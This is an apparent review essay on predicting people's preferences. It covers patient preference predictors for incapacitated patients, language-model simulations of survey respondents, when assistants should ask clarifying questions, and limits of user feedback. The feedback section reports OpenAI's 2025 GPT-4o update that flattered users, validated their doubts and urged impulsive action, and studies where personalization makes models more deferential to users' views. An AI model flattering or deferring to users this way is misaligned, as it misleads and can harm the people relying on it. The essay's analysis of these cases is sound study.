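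The small benefit to surrogates matters as much as the 81.7%. On those counts, there must have been at least 16 decisions where the predictor was right and the surrogate wrong, yet with its help surrogates gained only four correct answers out of 60, which could easily be chance. If the pattern holds in a larger study, it would mean surrogates mostly kept to their own judgment, and a hospital could have an accurate tool and see little improvement in decisions.

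NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes another tool that learns how someone's priorities, such as longevity and independence, shift between situations. The developers report 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. Such agreement tests prediction only if participants choose before they see the tool's suggestion, because people may accept a reasonable suggestion they would not have come up with themselves.

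Training such a tool can also change what people say they want. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people used five scenarios to teach an AI agent to make care decisions for them. Nine revised at least one stated preference in the process. Some did so to steer the agent's reasoning, while others had changed their views. A tool that weighted all five scenarios equally would mix people's first thoughts with their considered ones.

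### The average answer, the person and the noise

Ahn and colleagues tested personal prediction by splitting each answer into parts, to separate how well a model predicts people in general from how well it predicts a particular person.

Suppose a survey asks people how much they like jazz, from 0 to 100, and the average answer is 55. Ana usually says about 80, but today she says 84, which is 29 points above the average. Of those 29 points, 25 are stable, because she would give them again next month, and 4 are noise. If Ana rates everything about 5 points higher than other people do, 5 of the stable points come from that habit and the other 20 are specific to jazz.

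Predicting the average answer, say 55, for everyone uses no information about any individual, but it will be fairly close for most people. The researchers compared this approach with predictions from language models that had a description of each person. They took the predictions from four earlier projects and always left the person being predicted out of the average.

| Dataset | Language model | Average answer |
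|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 (2,058 people, over 500 questions each) | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Megastudy (18 later studies with people from the same pool) | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| SocSci210 (40 social science studies not used in training) | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| US election survey, 2016 | 75.3 | 76.6 |

Scores run from 0 to 100 and are comparable only within a row. The average scored higher than the models every time, by one to three points. One reason is that the models had to estimate the average as well as the person's difference from it, and they got the average wrong. In the Megastudy, their average prediction for a question differed from the actual average by 8.6 points.

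The models were only slightly able to predict which participants would be above the average and which below. The weak link between predicted and actual differences almost vanished when the researchers reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, so the models were using the descriptions.

People in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, and comparing the two sets of answers shows how much a stand-in could have predicted. The table gives the share of variation around the average answer that each source of information accounts for. The third figure is the square of the correlation between people's first and second answers (0.612).

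| What the prediction uses | Share of variation |
|---|---|
| The person's survey record, read by a language model | 5% |
| The same record, with a statistical model trained on other people's answers to the question | 15% |
| The person's own answer four weeks earlier | 37% |
| The most that any stand-in could predict | 61% |

About 39% of the variation was noise. Nearly all the rest was specific to the question, as with Ana's liking for jazz, and general habits such as rating everything highly made up only 6%. Earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific part. The language model recovered about 10% of that part, but about a third of the general habits.

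Giving the model more information about a person improved its predictions only slightly. In the Megastudy, the share of variation that GPT-4.1 predicted rose from 0.1% with no description to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the person's full survey record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better with the same record. Training on people's answers made the models' predictions more varied, and in the Megastudy nearly as varied as real answers, but less accurate about which person would give which answer. A developer who checks only whether simulated users disagree as much as real ones would have judged the trained models better despite their lower accuracy.

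### Whether the results conflict

These findings seem to conflict with Park and colleagues' simulations, which clearly beat the most common answer, but part of the difference comes from the scoring. On a five-point scale, an average of 3 is never more than two steps from anyone's answer, so it scores well when answers are graded by closeness. It is an exact match only for people who chose 3, and Park and colleagues counted exact matches on many questions whose answers have no natural order. Knowing the person can therefore improve a stand-in's score more under their method.

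How well a person's answers can be predicted also depends on the subject. The survey that Park and colleagues used asks a lot about politics and society, where knowing one of a person's opinions helps a lot in predicting others. Ahn and colleagues found that the subject made a difference even within a single dataset. The language model recovered about 24% of the stable, question-specific part of people's answers on 10 questions about government policies, but less than 1% on 29 other questions, although people's answers to those were nearly as stable.

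Most of the results therefore fit the explanation that personal data helps when it bears closely on the question. An earlier answer to the same question is the best predictor. Views on one policy help predict views on another, but a person's age or religion helps predict almost nothing. For chatbots, the user's criteria for a particular request help far more than a list of their old questions.

Closely related past choices are not enough for a good prediction, though. Prompted language models gained almost nothing from seeing kidney choices, which were as relevant as examples can be. In Twin-2K-500, the statistical model gained three times as much from the same records as the language model did, though it had also seen how other people answered each question. Prompted models seem poor at working out how much weight one person gives to each consideration. Ahn and colleagues point out that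 their comparison can't show whether the descriptions lacked the relevant facts or the model failed to use them, and both probably happened.

Marchegiani (2026) uses this dependence on relevant data to argue against personalized predictors for patients, which would be language models trained on a patient's digital footprint. If the footprint contains evidence about the treatment decision, she argues, nobody needs a predictor, and if it doesn't, a predictor won't help. The second claim fits the evidence well, but the first is too strong, because a footprint can contain relevant evidence without containing a clear instruction. A patient may have made twenty remarks about independence and pain without mentioning ventilators. A relative is unlikely to remember all twenty, and the results on policy questions suggest that a model can learn something from related views. But a gain of that size would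 not justify treating the prediction as if the patient had spoken.

For AI ratings, models, like human raters, seem to need to be told the user's preferences that bear on the choice at hand instead of general facts about the user. When the same trade-off comes up repeatedly and the developer can measure it, as with length or the number of code comments, a simple model fitted to the user's choices may do better than a large language model reading about those choices. This is an inference from the kidney study, and nobody has shown it for chatbot users.

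A system that predicts a user's choices from their past ones should be tested to see whether it has learned about that user or only about users in general. The developer can test it on the same held-out choices under three conditions: with the user's own data, with no personal data, and with the data of another user picked at random. If the user's own data does no better than none, the system is not worth using. If it does no better than the other user's data, any gain came from something other than knowing the user, such as a longer prompt or more training. The developer should also check that the chosen and rejected answers have the same formatting.

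## When to ask the user instead of predicting

If a stand-in knows little about individual users, the developer can ask the users themselves. Asking every time would wear people out, and users also misjudge what serves them. The developer can check a sample of real cases to see where asking is worth the trouble.

### A checking procedure

1. Draw cases at random from real use, and sort them by topic and user group before anyone sees a score.
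2. Show each user two answers to their own prompt and record which one they prefer, asking about some pairs twice.
3. Score each stand-in's blind predictions against the majority guess and the repeat-answer ceiling, within every topic and group.
4. Keep the stand-in where it beats the majority guess. Elsewhere, ask the user, unless nearly all users want the same thing.

If a prompt comes from only one person, the baseline can instead be a reward model that is trained on other users' choices and given no information about this user.

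The margin of error for a stand-in's agreement, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

margin = 1.96 × √(agreement × (1 − agreement) / number of cases)

At 68% agreement across 400 independent cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 400) = 0.046, so the true agreement rate is probably within 4.6 percentage points of 68%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

Ten choices from each of 40 users give less information than 400 independent choices, because a stand-in that misreads someone's taste once will probably misread it again. Even a modest correlation of 0.1 between results for the same user makes the 400 choices worth only about 210 independent ones and raises the margin of error to 6.3 points. One or two choices from each of several hundred users would be better.

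Showing that a stand-in beats the majority guess takes more cases. When there are two possible answers, only the cases where the two predictions differ can show which is more accurate. Suppose they differ in 120 of the 400 cases, and the stand-in is right in 68 of those. The stand-in is four percentage points more accurate overall, but luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real lead of that size, a developer would need about 1,500 cases.

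Splitting 400 cases evenly among eight topics leaves 50 in each, with a margin of error of about 13 points. It makes sense to start with a few broad topics where stand-ins probably differ in accuracy, such as technical questions and emotional support. If a developer tries many small groups, some stand-ins will score best by luck, so any stand-in that appears best needs a second test on new cases.

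### What a question is worth

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement it brings to the result:

value of asking = expected result after the user's answer − expected result of acting now

Suppose 70% of users prefer a short answer and 30% a long one, and each user gets a value of 1 from the answer they prefer and 0 from the other. A chatbot that gives everyone the short answer provides an average value of 0.70. If users reply accurately, asking first raises the average to 1.00, a gain of 0.30. Asking makes sense when that gain is larger than the burden of reading and answering the question. If 95% of users prefer short answers, the gain is only 0.05, and the chatbot should usually just give the short answer.

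The value of asking also depends on what the user will do with the result. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The wood of the table matters a lot if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, but hardly at all otherwise.

Researchers trained a model to ask better questions by hiding some details from image descriptions and having it question a simulated user who knew the full description. The model was rewarded for the share of hidden details it recovered. In 456 sessions, 76 people then used assistants to reproduce reference images. They matched the images better with the trained model, while answering fewer questions and spending less time. But these participants had a target to match, and many real users don't know what they want until they see a result.

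*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that lists several things the user may mean and simulates how someone who meant each of them would answer a question. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

In a test on cooking tasks for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% of the preferences of users it had not seen before. A model trained specifically for these tasks satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR's score depended partly on examples of what other users wanted. Without them, it satisfied about 50%, close to the score of a system that always asked, but it asked only one eleventh as many questions.

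In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked simulated users fewer questions when they could correct a wrong answer afterwards, because it could learn the same thing from a correction. This works for a recipe, which the user can reject at a glance, but not for an email that the AI has already sent.

### Models that guess instead of asking

Models often guess even when they can tell that a request is unclear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because three film versions cast different actresses. When the models had to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most recognized well over half of the ambiguous ones. When they only had to answer, none asked for clarification in more than about 5% of cases.

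These models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. They were worse at detecting ambiguity than they seem, since many also classified a large share of the clear questions as ambiguous.

Su and Cardie argue that models ask too few clarifying questions because training rewards answers that raters find helpful. This is plausible because a rater who assumes they know what the user meant will see a clarifying question as a delay, even if the instructions allow one.

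Newer models still ask too little. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on 130 phone tasks for a simulated user with 3,051 recorded past activities. In one task, the user wanted a table at "my usual restaurant" the next day. The agent could find the restaurant in the records but had to ask about the time and the number of guests. Claude Opus 5 did best, but it asked for only 44% of the details that the user alone could supply and got everything right in only 47.7% of tasks. Some agents failed to recognize that they needed to ask. For example, one that had to book a round trip kept the dates the app had filled in.

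Agents given more of the user's history got better at inferring habits, but not at noticing what the history did not settle. As one model, Qwen3.8-27B, received more history, the share of necessary details it asked the user for fell from 33.6% to 21.2%.

Ning and colleagues also told two of the agents to clear up anything uncertain with the user before starting.

| Agent | Tasks fully right | Necessary details it asked for | Requests that were necessary | Messages to the user per task |
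|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, clarifying first | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 1.37 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, clarifying first | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% | 0.84 |

Claude Sonnet 5 needed about eight extra messages for each additional task it got right. Most people would accept that many messages for a flight booking but not for a playlist.

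### What users' own feedback gets wrong

The checking procedure treats the user's choice as correct, but people may like an answer that doesn't serve them well. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act impulsively.

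The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says that this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can also favour agreeable answers. Other changes involved memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also saw cases where the model's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

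Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

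In this case, the testers standing in for users noticed something that the users' ratings didn't show. The testers knew OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy, while a user who received one flattering reply had little reason to object. User feedback still helped reveal the problem after launch. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes, so it doesn't show how much harm the thumbs data did.

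OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the update, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. An immediate thumbs-up records only a person's first reaction to an answer, which may change on reflection. For example, someone who shows a chatbot an angry email may be glad when it praises the email, but by evening wish it had advised against sending it.

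A developer could go back to some users after they have acted on an answer and ask which answer they now wish they had received. This differs from repeating a question to measure noise, because the user has learned something in between. Later judgments can also be flawed, however, since a person may praise reckless investment advice that happened to make them money.

Personalization could make models more likely to tell users what they want to hear. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) had nine models reply to the same messages with and without a description of an invented user, and an AI judge compared the replies. When the messages asked for personal advice, the personalized reply was more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only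 27%, so the models were both warmer and more willing to challenge the user. But in debates, the personalized reply was more open to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons.

When a user disagreed with Qwen3 235B, one of the models tested, adding only simple demographic facts about the user made its reply more open to the user's view in 83.5% of comparisons. Adding neutral text had no effect. Demographic facts hardly help predict which answer a user prefers, so including them in a profile may make a model more deferential without giving it useful information.

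Kelley and Riedl also created 250 scenarios in which a user's immediate preference conflicts with a long-term goal, such as wanting extreme workouts while hoping to avoid injury. Over ten rounds of argument, Qwen3 235B's replies increasingly favored the immediate preference. Adding a profile made no significant difference, but the replies shifted more often when the simulated user argued from personal experience. Some of this shift may be reasonable, because experience is evidence about what suits a person. Since no real users took part, the study can't show which replies people would have endorsed later.

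### Whether an accurate prediction is enough

The difference between a momentary choice and a considered one also affects what a medical predictor should aim for. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend a proposed language model trained on a patient's writing and records. They want it to follow the patient's deeper values, even where the patient would have chosen something else. They argue that if a man always refused drips because of a morbid fear of needles, doctors should not withhold intravenous medicine for that reason once he is incapacitated.

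This makes the predictor harder to test. Earp and colleagues would compare its predictions with what people choose in hypothetical cases while they can still decide. If someone whose deeper values favor accepting a drip refuses it out of fear, a predictor that identified those values correctly would be scored as wrong. Its developers could also explain away real mistakes by saying that the choice did not reflect the patient's values.

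Even a predictor that was always right would not settle the moral question of whether others should act on its predictions. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains that substituted judgment combines a factual question, what the patient would have chosen, with the moral claim that others should act on the answer. Some critics think acting on a correct prediction can still fail to respect a patient's autonomy.

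Suppose a predictor infers from a woman's postcode and education that she would refuse dialysis. The prediction may be right, but neither fact is her reason for refusing. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes two related objections. O'Neil argues that a prediction should use only information the patient would accept as relevant to forming their preferences. John and Sharadin argue that a machine cannot appreciate a patient's reasons.

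Earp's coauthors include David Wendler and Annette Rid, who proposed the original demographic predictor. The group thinks that using the patient's own words partly answers the first objection. They reply to the second that knowing whether a grandfather wants treatment helps even if nobody understands exactly why. A model could also show his family an old email in which he said he would never want to live without being able to communicate, and they could decide how much weight to give it. Earp and colleagues also stress that the alternative is usually to rely on a relative, who is often wrong, and that the predictor would advise people rather than replace them.

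In *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Funer and Hempeler (2026) follow Buchanan and Brock in arguing that an advance directive is more than evidence of what a patient would choose. Writing one is itself a choice, much like signing a contract. Better data cannot remove this objection to prediction, because even a perfectly accurate prediction can be made without the patient having decided anything.

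Both sides rank a patient's stated wishes above inferred ones, and they disagree mainly about where to invest. Funer and Hempeler want digital tools that help people think through their wishes, record them and revise them later. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of promoting advance directives have had limited success, and they cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

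Funer and Hempeler give a good reason to follow a patient's directive over a prediction, but it doesn't help a patient who never wrote a directive. Earp and colleagues have the better case for that patient, though they are too optimistic about accuracy. Citing early results from Park and colleagues' simulations, they suggest that a predictor with 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates. But the 85% in those simulations was relative to how often people repeated their own answers. If people repeat their answers 80% of the time, the predictor is right 68% of the time (85% of 80%), the same as the surrogates.

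Some proposals combine prediction with the patient's own statements. Ballantyne and Style suggest that a predictor could draft an advance directive while the patient can still correct and approve it, and Earp and colleagues welcome the idea. The patient would then have made a choice, although some patients might approve a draft without much thought.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) proposes a search tool instead of a predictor. The tool would find a patient's past remarks relevant to the treatment, quote them with their date and context, and sort them into those for and against. Relatives and doctors would then decide what the remarks mean. The tool could mislead a family if it missed the remarks on one side.

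### Who decides whether to use a prediction

For *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), Howard, Rivlin and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult within the past three years. Twenty-one would support using a predictor of patients' preferences if it made surrogates more accurate. Some thought it would give them a starting point. A woman deciding for her husband of more than 60 years said it might reassure surrogates that they were not alone.

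But 24 of the 26 said that surrogates should decide whether to use the predictor. Some feared that hospitals might otherwise use it to deny patients expensive care. Howard and colleagues contrast this with earlier research in which most patients preferred the method that predicted their wishes more accurately, even over one that spared their families stress. A surrogate could therefore refuse to use the predictor when the patient would have wanted it used.

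The abstract says that the five surrogates who opposed the predictor all based their decisions on the patient's best interests, but the results section gives this reason for only two of them. Several supporters thought that other surrogates might need a predictor but that they did not, because they knew what the patient wanted. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so if surrogates choose whether to use the predictor, some of those who need it most may never use it.

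The interviews were few, and clinicians recruited surrogates they already knew, so the exact numbers matter less than the conflict itself. Howard and colleagues suggest that doctors encourage patients to discuss in advance how they want others to decide for them, as well as which treatments they want. Doctors could also follow the prediction unless the surrogate objects.

### Users who can still answer

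Much of this debate arises because nobody can ask the patient. Chatbot users can usually answer for themselves, so a developer has less excuse for relying on a prediction.

Funer and Hempeler's point that a choice is more than evidence applies to these users too. Suppose 95% of users prefer short answers, people misstate their preference 10% of the time, and a user asks for a long answer. The chance that this user will really prefer the long one is only

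(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 32%

A system designed only for accuracy would therefore send the short answer. That would be absurd, because the system would be treating the user's request as evidence of what they want instead of following it.

Prediction is easier to justify when the choice is small and the user can reverse it. A model can choose the length of a paragraph without asking, for example, because a user who wants more can say so. But an agent needs the user's permission before it spends money, sends a message or deletes a file, even if it accurately predicts that the user would agree.

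Stating wishes in advance suits chatbot users well. ChatGPT already lets people write custom instructions about how it should answer. A model could draft these from past conversations for the user to correct, like the pre-filled advance directive. Users could also say how often they are willing to answer questions, so the developer wouldn't have to guess how burdensome they find them.

The needle example applies only partly to chatbot users. A user who asks for an extreme workout plan might prefer a safer one on reflection. If the user were in a coma, someone else would have to decide which preference should count, but here the chatbot can explain the risk of injury and let the user choose. Surrogates claim the right to decide because they are responsible for someone who can't, and a rater has no similar claim when the user can be asked.
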